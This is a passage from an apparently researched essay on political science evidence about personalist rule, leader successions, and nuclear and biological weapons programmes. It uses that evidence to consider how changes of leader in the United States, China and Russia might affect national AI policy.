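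| Veto players | Branches of government that can block a change | −0.86% | Yes |
| Geddes and colleagues' categories | Whole regimes, sorted by type | −0.64% | No |
| Geddes and colleagues' index | The eight yes-or-no items | +0.12% | No |
| Polity's executive constraints | Formal limits on the ruler | +0.06% | No |
| V-Dem's presidentialism | Courts, legislature and other oversight | +0.23% | No |

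Only two of the six measures show a clear growth penalty, and the index that covers security forces and loyalty most directly shows none. Blattman and colleagues conclude that if autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones account for it. That is a fair reading of the table, but it is much weaker than saying that personal rule has been shown to slow growth. With other income data, the penalty for Geddes and colleagues' categories usually becomes significant, but on V-Dem's measure personalist autocracies sometimes do significantly better.

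The measures disagree because they hardly measure the same thing. Among autocracies, the correlations between them run from 0.12 to 0.46. Different measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all correlate at between 0.73 and 0.92. Blattman and colleagues also had to cut each scale in two, so a ruler just above the line counts as fully personalist and one just below it as not personalist at all. (Using the continuous scores instead left the results broadly the same.)

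Even a well-established growth penalty would only partly answer whether leaders matter more under personal rule, because an average can't show how much rulers differ from one another. If every personalist ruler lowered his country's growth by exactly one point, the penalty would be large but the leader effect would be zero. Growth does vary more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, but Easterly and Pennings's work on noisy growth gives reason to be cautious about attributing that variation to leaders. Jones and Olken's small group of autocrats without parties is still the more direct evidence.

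The possible causes of the penalty are more useful for thinking about AI. On Gandhi and Sumner's index, private investment was lower under personal rule, but public investment was not. Investors have reason to hold back when no party or legislature can stop the ruler from seizing a company or changing the rules. A personalist government might therefore fund AI laboratories but struggle to attract private money for data centres. Rulers may also make worse decisions when they choose subordinates for loyalty and frighten them into silence. This should matter more for AI than for most subjects, because few heads of government can judge technical claims without help.

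### Where the United States, China and Russia stand

The datasets don't cover any of the three powers up to the present. The *Ruling Party Personalism Data Set* covers democracies from 1991 to 2020 and autocracies from 1946 to 2010. The scores for individual dictators that Blattman and colleagues used also end around 2010.

| Country | Scale | Last year | Leader at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracies | 2020 | Donald Trump |
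| China | Dictatorships | 2010 | Hu Jintao |
| Russia | Dictatorships | 2010 | Vladimir Putin or Dmitry Medvedev |

The last entry is a real disagreement between datasets. When Medvedev became president in 2008, Putin became prime minister, but most observers thought Putin kept control. Four of the series in Blattman and colleagues' charts list Medvedev as Russia's leader, while Geddes and colleagues' index continues to list Putin. Whether a researcher finds a change of leader in 2008 therefore depends on whether they define the leader by constitutional office or by actual power.

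China is no easier to classify. Geddes and colleagues class it as a party regime, and Blattman and colleagues describe China after Mao as relatively institutionalised. But only some of the six measures code Mao as a personalist ruler, even though he could launch the Cultural Revolution. That disagreement would make them an uncertain guide to Xi Jinping even if they covered his time in office. A newer index, *Personalism in Dictatorships*, ranks leaders on 11 yes-or-no indicators, but it codes each leader's time in office as a whole, so it can't show a leader gaining power over the years.

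Specialists agree more about whether power in China and Russia has become more personal than about how personal it is now. Frantz and colleagues wrote in 2021 that China had moved from collegial rule towards personalism under Xi, and his later purges of officials and generals also suggest this. Blattman and colleagues think that both Xi and Putin have systematically removed checks on their power, and that post-communist Russia was never as institutionalised as China. These are informed judgements rather than scores, but they justify treating Russia as the more personalist of the two.

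Trump reached the presidency without having held any public office, which raises the American personalism score, but he didn't found the Republican Party, which lowers it on one of the two most informative items. The scale deliberately leaves out how a leader treats courts, the legislature and the press, and its data end before his second term. American and Russian scores can't be compared because they are on different scales, the first based mostly on a politician's career before office and the second largely on control over armed men.

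### Is American foreign policy now personal?

Without scores, the claim that all three powers now have personal rule rests on argument. Elizabeth Saunders, the political scientist who questioned Harvey's case about Gore and Iraq, has argued that the United States now makes foreign policy as a personalist dictatorship would. A country can hold free elections and still have no one who can restrain the president's foreign policy between them, so her claim is narrower than it may sound. In Weeks's terms, the United States lacks insiders who can restrain the leader. Advisers who depend on the president's favour won't resist him, and neither will members of Congress who fear his voters.

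Gunitsky and Sinanoglu extend the argument to international politics. They contrast the tense but fairly stable Cold War with a period in which three leaders take risks that nobody around them questions. In the Telling the Future interview *Seva Gunitsky on the Personalist Global Order*, Gunitsky says the 1930s were the last time several of the most powerful countries had personalist leaders at once.

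The comparison with the 1930s is also a reason for caution. Gunitsky notes that critics accused Franklin Roosevelt of becoming a dictator, and that Roosevelt ignored the custom of serving only two terms. Yet American institutions outlived him, and in 1951 the country wrote the two-term limit into its constitution. Gunitsky also suggests that countries in crisis tend to turn to a strongman when their institutions fail to cope. If so, the crisis explains part of what he and Sinanoglu attribute to the leaders' whims, because the same public might have turned to another strongman.

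Goddard and Newman (2025), in *Further Back to the Future*, explain the same events differently. They compare the emerging order to the Europe of the Tudors and Habsburgs, when ruling families and their courts dealt with one another and states hardly figured. In this "neo-royalism", the main actors are cliques of relatives, loyalists and very rich business people around a ruler. A clique grants protection and market access as private favours and collects payments in return. Goddard and Newman cite Nvidia's agreement to give the American government 15 per cent of revenue for greater access to the Chinese market.

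The Nvidia deal only partly fits their account. The money was to go to the government, whereas a royal court would have kept it, and a president with no clique might also want revenue. Their stronger point is that such deals make companies depend on the ruler's goodwill. An AI company that needs an exemption this year has a reason to please the president next year, whatever the written policy is.

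Gunitsky and Sinanoglu trace policy to individual whims, so replacing the individual should change it. Goddard and Newman reject the idea that neo-royalism is a quirk of Trump's personality. If the clique around him wants the chip deals and stays in power after him, a successor from the same circle would probably keep them. The coalition would then explain the policy better than the leader does, even though outsiders would see one man making every announcement. Goddard and Newman describe neo-royalism as one of several contending orders and do not predict that it will win. They think Xi has reasons to resist it, since China did well under the old rules and he has built his legitimacy partly on fighting corruption.

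All of these accounts have to deal with the constraints that remain, and Gunitsky accepts that Trump still faces legal ones. Federal courts have ruled against tariffs he imposed under emergency powers, and the tariffs are Goddard and Newman's main example of a ruler extracting payments. Congress still controls spending and new statutes. But courts act slowly and only when somebody sues, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, so a president can do a great deal with existing powers before either responds.

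Elections and term limits affect how long a leader's choices last more than how free the leader is to make them. The American constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so Trump is due to leave office in January 2029. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Putin could run again. Even if the three countries' leaders had equal freedom today, Trump's policies would face replacement sooner and on a known date.

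Constraints can also weaken over time. Frantz and colleagues argue that politicians in a leader's personal party find it harder to organise against a power grab, and that appointees from his own circle have little future without him. Chávez won a fair election in 1998 and, on their coding, Venezuela was no longer a democracy by 2005. But he had founded his own party. In their data, such leaders' measured personalism rose by about 1.2 per cent for each extra year in office, while that of leaders chosen by an existing party did not rise on average. If Trump has turned an old party into a personal one, as Saunders's argument seems to require, he has done something unusual among elected leaders.

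All these constraints depend on other people. A court ruling binds a president because officials obey it, and a dictator who orders troops into the streets needs soldiers willing to go. The estimates of leader effects come from a world in which rulers needed thousands of such people. If AI systems could run ministries, watch the population and operate weapons, a ruler would need fewer officials and soldiers, so fewer people could refuse an order, leak a plan or join a coup. *c* would then rise everywhere, even where the law had not changed, and the historical estimates would be too low. The main objection is that people still have to build, power, repair and direct the machines, so the ruler would depend on engineers, chip suppliers and a few commanders instead of clerks and soldiers. Those people might even be harder to ignore, because a small group can agree to refuse more easily than a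 large one, unless the ruler can replace them as easily as he now replaces a minister.

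## How often does policy change when the leader does?

Even when nobody could refuse the previous ruler, the next one may keep the same policies. Researchers have studied several decades of successions to see how often this happens. It depends largely on whose support the new leader needs.

### A new person or a new coalition

In 1990 John Major replaced Margaret Thatcher as British prime minister, but both relied on the Conservative Party to stay in office. When Tony Blair replaced Major in 1997, the groups supporting the government changed too. If leaders mainly serve the people who keep them in power, policy should change more in a year like 1997 than in a year like 1990.

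Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura built the CHISOLS (Change in Source of Leader Support) dataset to record such differences. It first covered 2,412 leaders of 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year* describes how the researchers first established who led each country and when leaders changed, then identified each leader's support coalition and checked whether it differed from the predecessor's. The yearly count leaves out minor changes and any that lasted 30 days or less. Because the coding is based on a leader's backers and not on what the leader did, researchers can use it to test whether policy changes when the backers do.

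Mattes, Leeds and Carroll ran that test on votes in the United Nations General Assembly in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015). Nearly every government votes there on dozens of resolutions a year, so researchers can place countries on a common scale and measure how far each one moves. In autocracies, votes shifted more when the new leader relied on different groups for support than the old one had, but such a change made much less difference in democracies.

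Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found the same contrast in economic sanctions and military alliances. They argue that the way democracies choose leaders weakens a new leader's incentive to change course, and that the rules for making policy reduce the opportunity. In the formula *c* × *d*, elections reduce *d* and legislatures reduce *c*. They found that democracies' foreign policies are no less stable than those of autocracies, and often more consistent, although people often think democracies are unreliable partners because they change governments so often.

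Trade was the exception, since a new coalition made change more likely in democracies as well. This makes the future of controls on AI chips hard to forecast, because they restrict trade but serve much the same purpose as sanctions. An American opposition party that wins the presidency should leave most of them in place if they behave like sanctions, but may well rewrite them if they behave like trade policy. The second seems more likely for licences, which need no vote in Congress and so lack one of the two constraints that Leeds and Mattes describe. That is a judgement, since none of these tests included AI.

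A government can change its UN vote without spending money or giving up a weapon, so these votes bear most directly on one part of an AI posture, its stance towards international agreements.

All these studies compare a new leader with the predecessor, not with the runner-up. When an opposition party wins an election, the two comparisons give similar results, because the loser was usually the incumbent or someone from the incumbent's party. After a dictator's death, the results can be very different, because the rivals for the succession may all want to drop the same policy.

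### When a dictator dies

Deaths in office are the successions that outsiders tend to await with the most hope or fear. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that both are usually misplaced. They examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and compared what followed with what happened when autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die* gives their main figures:

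| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in office | 16 years | 7 years |
| Coup in the year of the change | 6% | 32% |
| Regime intact the next year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |

The gap between the two groups is 44 percentage points after both one year and five years, so nearly all of it opens within the first year. This makes sense, since a revolution often removes the leader and the regime together. The table doesn't show that a natural death protects a regime, because a dictator who dies naturally after 16 years in power has usually kept his inner circle content, and its members have good reason to agree on a replacement before they lose their positions by quarreling.

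Of 79 dictatorships, 87 per cent survived the first year after the leader's death. Personal rule made collapse more likely. The leader's death brought down 22 per cent of highly personalised dictatorships, compared with 6 per cent of institutionalised ones. When a regime fell, a new dictatorship followed in 70 per cent of cases and democracy in 30 per cent, but those percentages describe only about ten countries.

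A surviving regime can still change its policies. Good Authority gives the example of Uzbekistan, where Islam Karimov died in September 2016 after ruling since independence. Within two months, power had passed smoothly to his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the political system was intact. But within about a year Mirziyoyev had freed the exchange rate and begun to repair relations with neighbouring countries. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz would count Uzbekistan as a case of continuity because the regime survived, so their 87 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often policies survive.

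A later study by the same researchers, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *After Putin* (2022), comes closer to measuring policy. It covers autocracies between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies, and finds that repression tends to ease in the five years after a leader goes, most of all if that leader was a personalist who had ruled for at least twenty years. The researchers suggest that some of this improvement may be a return to normal that owes little to the successor, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign.

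They expect less change in foreign policy when the successor comes from the same elite, because its members share the predecessor's broad aims. A revolt removes more of the elite, so policy can change more. Of the reigns that lasted twenty years or more, 24 per cent ended in revolt and 31 per cent ended with the leader's death.

### Leaders whom assassins hit or missed

Insiders often have time to prepare for a leader's natural death, but usually not for an assassination. However, countries where people try to kill the leader are unusual, so comparing them with all other countries would be misleading. *Hit or Miss* (Jones and Olken, 2009) instead compares successful attempts with failed ones, using attacks on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Whether a leader survives an attack is largely a matter of luck. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall about thirteen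 minutes before a bomb exploded there.

Countries whose autocrat was assassinated were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than countries whose autocrat survived an attempt, and these moves lasted, on average. This is good evidence that individual autocrats can hold back change, because the two groups differed mainly in whether the attempt happened to succeed.

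The finding seems to conflict with the calm that follows natural deaths. Part of the explanation may be that it rests on a comparison between successful and failed assassinations. An autocrat who survives an attack can use it to justify a crackdown, which would widen the gap between the two. Assassins also tend to strike when a ruler has active enemies. Even with the 13-point difference, most assassinations did not lead to democracy.

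### Does naming an heir keep policy steady?

Insiders can unite behind a successor more easily if they already know who it will be. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania accepted term limits and a rule that made the vice-president next in line, and when he retired in 1985 the ruling party stayed in power. Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea also had a party, a legislature and regular elections, but no clear rule of succession. When he died in 1984, the army seized power before a successor had been chosen. Anne Meng draws this contrast in *Constraining Dictatorship*, where she counts 44 per cent of autocratic successions from 1946 to 2008 as not peaceful.

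Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, argues that a succession rule must protect the current leader from a coup and leave the heir strong enough to take over. A vice-president's money, staff and followers discourage other factions from challenging him, which a title alone would not do. African autocracies that named the vice-president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. Term limits mattered much less in Meng's data, because they set when a leader must leave but not who takes over.

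A strong heir may take power before the ruler is ready to give it up. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 but kept control of the Security Council. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount that during protests in January 2022, Tokayev took control of the council from him and arrested his allies. Lee (2026) estimates in an undergraduate thesis, *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, that autocracies had a formal successor only about 21 per cent of the time between 1966 and 2023.

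That caution also weakens the case for succession rules. Sharman estimated the risk of a coup for 2,400 country-years in 103 autocracies and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk was high. If rulers name heirs only when they already feel safe, that safety, rather than the rules, may explain the peaceful succession. Meng's comparison of Tanzania with Guinea can't rule this out.

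A peaceful succession does not guarantee the same policies, since an heir can change the ruling coalition afterwards, as Biya did in Cameroon. Naming an heir probably makes a sudden break in policy less likely, but this is an inference, because the research measures coups and peaceful handovers rather than policy.

### The Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao

Joseph Stalin died in March 1953 and Mao Zedong in September 1976. After each death, the country's Communist Party stayed in power, but important policies changed.

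| | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Within about a year | Amnesty for about 1.2 million prisoners; end of the "Doctors' Plot" case against mostly Jewish doctors; armistice in Korea; promises of more consumer goods | Arrest of the "Gang of Four", Mao's radical allies; return of Deng Xiaoping; official end of the Cultural Revolution |
| Over several years | Withdrawal from Austria and reconciliation with Yugoslavia (1955); Nikita Khrushchev's speech against Stalin (1956); release of most political prisoners | Diplomatic relations with the United States (1979); special zones for foreign investment (from 1980); a return to family farming |
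| Unchanged | One-party rule; central planning; collective farms; control of Eastern Europe; the nuclear weapons programme | One-party rule; the claim to Taiwan; the nuclear weapons programme |

The first Soviet changes came too fast to be the work of one new leader. The amnesty took place three weeks after Stalin's death, when Georgy Malenkov, the security chief Lavrentiy Beria and Khrushchev were sharing power and watching one another. All of them had reason to end the terror, which had killed many officials of their rank. The Doctors' Plot had looked like the start of another purge. On these points Stalin's own effect was large, since the policy changed almost as soon as he was gone, but it hardly mattered which of the three succeeded him. (The Korean armistice is less clear, because the United States also had a new president in 1953.)

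The rivals' public statements were a poor guide to what they would do later. Malenkov promised consumer goods, and in March 1954 he warned that another world war would mean the end of civilisation. Khrushchev sided with heavy industry and joined the attacks on Malenkov, who lost the premiership in February 1955. Khrushchev then promised better living standards himself and declared in 1956 that war with the capitalist countries was not inevitable.

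The historian Joseph Torigian thinks this was typical. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), he says that Chinese elite politics "was not a problem of competing policy platforms" and that success depended on managing one's relationship with a suspicious top leader. This differs from the usual account, in which Deng the reformer defeated Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, who had pledged to uphold whatever Mao had decided. In *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023), Torigian accepts that reform-minded leaders emerged in both countries, but argues that they won through intrigue and the backing of the security services.

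If he is right, Deng's leader effect was smaller than China's transformation suggests. Hua had ordered the arrest of the Gang of Four, and he was already buying foreign industrial equipment before Deng became the dominant leader in late 1978. He might have continued in that direction. It is harder to know whether he would have accepted family farming, which undid one of Mao's central achievements. Hua owed his position to Mao, who had purged Deng twice, so Hua had more to lose than Deng by repudiating Mao.

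The winner's authority also affected how secure he was afterwards. In The Diplomat's *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (2022), Torigian lists Deng's advantages, including his prestige as a senior revolutionary, his ties to the army and a party tradition of obeying the top leader. Khrushchev's position was weaker, and after he fell in 1964 some of the liberalisation was reversed under Brezhnev.

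These successions don't fit the coalition explanation neatly. Both new leaderships depended on the same party as before, so a count of coalition changes would probably miss them. Within each party, though, the balance had shifted from the ruler's favourites towards officials who wanted security. These successions are also famous because policy changed, so they are a bad sample for judging how often it changes with the leader. By contrast, the Soviet Union kept its planned economy and went on fighting in Afghanistan after Brezhnev died in 1982 and after his successor, Yuri Andropov, died in 1984.

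### Conditions that favour a change of policy

A new support coalition is the predictor of policy change with the best evidence, because the finding covers many countries and several areas of foreign policy. But such a coalition is hard to recognise in advance. In a democracy, the new leader's party is a useful first test, but a party may contain both investors who want fewer rules for AI and workers who want more. A successor from the same party can favour either group, and a dataset that records only the party would show no change.

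There is less reason to expect new policies when there is no agreed successor. Rivals may compete for support by offering something new, as Malenkov did, but they may also avoid changing any programme that matters to a possible ally. An AI programme with military backing would be an obvious example. It is clearer that early announcements will be unreliable, because the person who makes them may not stay in power.

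A policy closely associated with a leader is an easy target for a successor who came to power by opposing him, as Biden's order on AI safety tests was for Trump. Under a chosen heir, such a policy may be safe at first and become vulnerable once the heir has support of his own. Hua Guofeng, for example, could not easily disown Mao while Mao's blessing was his main claim to lead.

How much a policy harmed the elite best explains whether it outlasted Stalin and Mao. Officials had feared for their lives under both men, whose successors soon made high politics less deadly. Nuclear weapons and one-party rule did not threaten those officials, and both survived. Support for AI development looks more like the nuclear programmes. It brings contracts to companies, budgets to ministries and prestige to everyone involved, so a new leader would have little reason to stop it.

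AI systems that let a ruler watch his own officials would be more like Stalin's terror, and those officials might want to switch them off as soon as he died. But each contender to succeed him would want to control such a system, or at least keep it from the others. Stalin's heirs faced that problem with the secret police. They arrested Beria, who ran it, in June 1953 and had him shot that December. They then kept the secret police but put it under closer party control.

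## What do nuclear and biological weapons programmes show?

Stalin and Mao each started a nuclear weapons programme that continued after his death. Nuclear weapons are the technology closest to AI for which researchers have used data from many countries to test the effects of leaders and regimes. There is much less evidence on biological weapons, but it includes one case in which a president ended a programme and another in which a programme continued in secret under several leaders.

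### Personal rule and the decision to seek the bomb

Older studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that this comparison hid a difference among autocracies, with personalist rulers more likely than other autocrats to seek them. A personalist ruler needs protection from foreign enemies, but an army strong enough to provide it could also overthrow him. Nuclear weapons ease that dilemma because scientists rather than soldiers build them. Such a ruler also has few colleagues who could object to the cost or to foreign sanctions.

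The 2012 draft by Way and Weeks tests this on the years 1946 to 2009. It scores how personalist a regime is mostly with eight yes-or-no questions, much like those Geddes and colleagues used. The score can change with the ruler, so China counts as personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin, and the Soviet Union under Stalin but not under Khrushchev. The effect Way and Weeks attribute to regime type is therefore partly an effect of individual leaders.

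Dangerous surroundings might produce both personal rule and an interest in nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks could not simply control for past conflicts, because personalist rulers start more of them, so doing so could hide part of the effect of personal rule. Instead, they controlled for the number of neighbouring countries, which a ruler can hardly change. This is a crude measure of danger, as South Korea faces a serious threat from its only land neighbour, North Korea. But the result held when they replaced it with lists of long-running rivalries.

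Researchers disagree about when some programmes began, so Way and Weeks used two lists of dates:

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent seeking the bomb, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years spent seeking the bomb, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of seeking it in a given year, personalist regimes against others | 5 to 11 times as high | 6 to 26 times as high |
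| Risk of starting a programme in a given year, personalist regimes against others | 2.5 to 3.0 times as high | 2.4 to 3.2 times as high |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The ranges come from models with different controls. The large numbers in the third row reflect both starting a programme and failing to finish one. A country leaves the data once it has the bomb, so Libya's failed effort from 1970 to 2003 counts for far more than a quick success. The fourth row covers only the start of a programme, where the effect is much smaller and is imprecise because so few countries started one. For the simplest model on Singh and Way's dates, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.9 to 6.7, which just includes 1, meaning no effect.

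Autocracies without personal rule did not differ significantly from democracies, which fits Weeks's argument that people other than voters can restrain a ruler.

### Leaders who had been rebels

A ruler's history may also affect the decision. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) compared 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 to test whether those who had once tried to overthrow a government were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They expected former rebels to prize national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and accept more risk. Their broad definition of a rebel includes Mao, but also Jawaharlal Nehru, who resisted British rule without violence, and Charles de Gaulle, who fought in uniform.

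Sixteen countries sought the bomb in those years, under 41 leaders. All of these countries except the United States and Britain had a former rebel in power at some point during the effort. In the main model, a former rebel had a nearly 25 per cent chance of seeking the bomb in a given year, compared with about 4 per cent for other leaders. Those percentages are much higher than the average because they apply to leaders who have just taken office or are already running a programme. In the raw figures for the 1980s, the shares were 8.4 per cent for former rebels and 2.2 per cent for other leaders.

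Selection could explain the association. A country that has recently been through a civil war or an occupation may want nuclear weapons for its own safety, and may also choose its leaders from the people who fought. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that the association held when they controlled for recent civil war, leaders who took power irregularly and the level of democracy, and when they compared different leaders of the same country.

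They then added personalist rule to the model, which allows a rare direct comparison of leader and regime. A rebel past multiplied the odds of seeking the bomb by about seven, and personalist rule by about three, though the second estimate was only marginally significant. The comparison can't settle which matters more, because the two overlap: some rebels go on to build personalist regimes. It does show that a leader's history helps predict who seeks the bomb, even after accounting for regime type.

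Even if a rebel past matters a great deal, a leader effect also depends on who else could have held office. In 1955 the other senior Chinese Communists had also fought in the revolution, so replacing Mao with one of them would have left another former rebel in charge, and *d* in the formula *c* × *d* could have been small. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also imagine a former rebel in place of Helmut Schmidt, who became West Germany's chancellor in 1974. In their model, this change raises the probability of a West German bomb programme from 28 to 76 per cent. That result is informative about Schmidt only if a former rebel could have become chancellor that year.

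Some leaders also inherited a programme rather than choosing one. France had seven heads of government while it sought the bomb between 1954 and 1959, and the work continued under all of them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz code all seven as former rebels, but their result held when they left France out, and when they counted only the start of a programme.

A more general objection is that there are too few cases. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) discusses tests by the political scientist Mark Bell, who found that none of 31 proposed causes of proliferation consistently explained or predicted it. Statistical models were especially poor at predicting cases that the researchers had held back. Solingen and Malnight agree that there are more explanations than cases, but they favour one that Bell did not test, the strength of coalitions that want an open economy.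 Governments that relied on such coalitions had more to lose from sanctions, and since the 1970s decisions to give up nuclear weapons have tended to accompany decisions to join the world economy.

There are also too few cases to forecast confidently from leaders' biographies. Park (2023), in *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, links the pursuit of nuclear weapons to leaders' university subjects, social class, and military and international experience, and proposes using such profiles for other emerging technologies. Only a few dozen leaders ever sought the bomb, so some traits will fit the record by chance. The finding about leaders with rebel experience has a clearer argument and has passed more tests, but Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) still describe such experience as only one of several factors for policymakers to consider.

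### Starting a programme and finishing it

A leader's power to order a nuclear weapon does not guarantee getting one. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans counts 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote. Those three took about 17 years on average, and North Korea's took 29. The later projects did worse even though the basic science had become widely available and most of the countries already had experience with research reactors.

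Hymans attributes the decline to management. Nuclear projects need scientists who take professional pride in their work and can report problems honestly. In states with weak institutions, leaders often interfere, replace competent managers or set impossible deadlines. According to a review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Josip Broz Tito ordered his generals to build a Yugoslav bomb after India's nuclear test in 1974, but they never produced one.

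In Iraq and Libya, the main problem was instead that neither ruler knew enough to interfere effectively, according to Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016). Saddam Hussein's scientists promised him a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. When they fell behind, they blamed an agency that his son-in-law ran, and Saddam responded by putting the son-in-law in charge of them. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the Libyan state, and the results were worse. Some staff did not come to work, sand clogged the pipes that cooled the research reactor, and technicians left equipment in its boxes for fear that the unstable electricity supply would ruin it.

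Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. If she is right, his personal power helped to launch the programme, weakened the state that had to carry it out, and then let him order the invasion that led to its destruction. She also writes in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made the bomb his main priority, so their programmes may have failed partly for lack of will.

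Personal rule doesn't always ruin such projects. Stalin's scientists tested a bomb four years after their dedicated effort began, and Mao's took nine. Gaurav Kampani, in a review in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), points out that politicians interfered more in the Chinese project than in the Iraqi one. He attributes Iraq's failure to build a bomb partly to its chief scientist's stubborn choice of method and partly to a shortage of skilled people and industry. Iraq also succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, which is hard to explain if dictators generally manage such projects badly.

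This evidence suggests that a personalist ruler can protect one favoured project if capable institutions still exist. Nie Rongzhen, a gifted manager, had the freedom to run Mao's programme, and Stalin's elite respected the nuclear scientists' autonomy. Gaddafi had no comparable organisation to protect. For a personalist ruler, *c* may be close to 1 for the decision but much lower for the result.

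### Nixon's decision and the Soviet secret

By 1969 the United States had spent 25 years developing biological weapons. The Army had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a testing site in Utah and an arsenal of agents, and the programme had just reached the point of success, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. On 25 November that year, President Richard Nixon renounced the programme. He renounced toxins as well in February 1970, and the government destroyed its whole stockpile over three years but continued defensive research.

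Nixon needed no vote in Congress to do this, so the decision looks like a clear case of one leader ending a weapons programme. But the idea did not begin with him. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, traces the steps:

1. In April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, expecting public criticism, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons.
2. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, supported the request, and the study began on 28 May.
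3. Officials submitted the options on 10 November.
4. Nixon chose to end the offensive biological programme, and a formal directive recorded his decision on 25 November.

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), a case study, attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors, according to a summary from the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2013).

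Had Nixon lost the close 1968 election, Hubert Humphrey would have become president. Humphrey had promoted arms control for years as a senator and would have faced the same critics. He might well have ended the programme too, although a Democrat might have found it harder to answer charges of weakness. Nixon's leader effect may therefore have been modest, even though the decision was momentous.

The Soviet government took the opposite course. In 1971 it dropped its opposition to a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons. Late that year the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, according to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972. American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site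 inspections from the British draft, which made cheating easier to hide.

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine organisation that hid weapons work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, it had some forty research and production sites, and about half its staff developed new weapons while the other half worked on cures and antidotes. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day the treaty took effect in 1975, and it continued under Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko and Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1989 a senior scientist defected to Britain and began to reveal it. Documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that Soviet officials still chose to keep concealing it.

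Four leaders in a row kept the programme, which suggests that the armed forces and Biopreparat sustained it. However, we know little about what each leader was told or decided. Most accounts come from former Biopreparat employees, and even its managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, according to a paper from the National Defense University. Each general secretary may have approved the programme afresh, or some may have left it alone to avoid a fight with the military.

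### How far the evidence applies to AI

These studies depend on being able to date a decision. A country either has a nuclear weapons programme in a given year or it doesn't, and a successful test usually marks the end. AI has no equivalent moment, because governments fund laboratories, buy software and loosen rules in hundreds of separate steps. Nobody could list AI "starts" the way Singh and Way list 17 nuclear ones. The ratios in the nuclear studies therefore can't be applied to AI posture as a whole. They may not be stable for nuclear weapons either, since Kaplow argues that the causes of proliferation have changed over the nuclear age. The direction of the effect could still hold for narrower yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a weapon may select and attack targets without human approval.

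Way and Weeks's account of motive may apply even better to such weapons than to nuclear ones. A ruler who fears his own officers would value a force that needs fewer of them. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, that force could help him against opponents at home as well as abroad.

Nuclear projects are also slow. They usually take longer than one American presidential term, so a later leader often decides whether to finish them. A government can adopt an AI system within months, so leaders can see more of their AI decisions carried out, and successors will more often have to remove a working system than cancel an unfinished one.

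Weak institutions held back the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya, but they should be less of an obstacle to using AI, because even a badly run state can cheaply rent or download a system. They should still be a serious obstacle to developing the most advanced systems, which requires skilled staff, reliable electricity and honest reports of failure. The finding that applies best to AI is that a leader's decision to pursue a programme doesn't ensure that the state can deliver it, so a dictator's grand AI plan is good evidence of his aims but a poor guide to what his country will have in five years.

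The civil uses of AI weaken the argument about constraints. Party elders or ministers might oppose a nuclear programme because it is expensive and invites sanctions, but many of them would welcome AI for the growth and contracts it brings. Personalist and institutionalised regimes should therefore differ less in their support for AI development than they did over nuclear weapons, though they may still differ over uses that carry obvious dangers. For those uses, Biopreparat is a closer precedent than any nuclear arsenal, because it also made medicines, which gave cover to its forbidden work. AI systems that serve both hospitals and armies offer similar cover.

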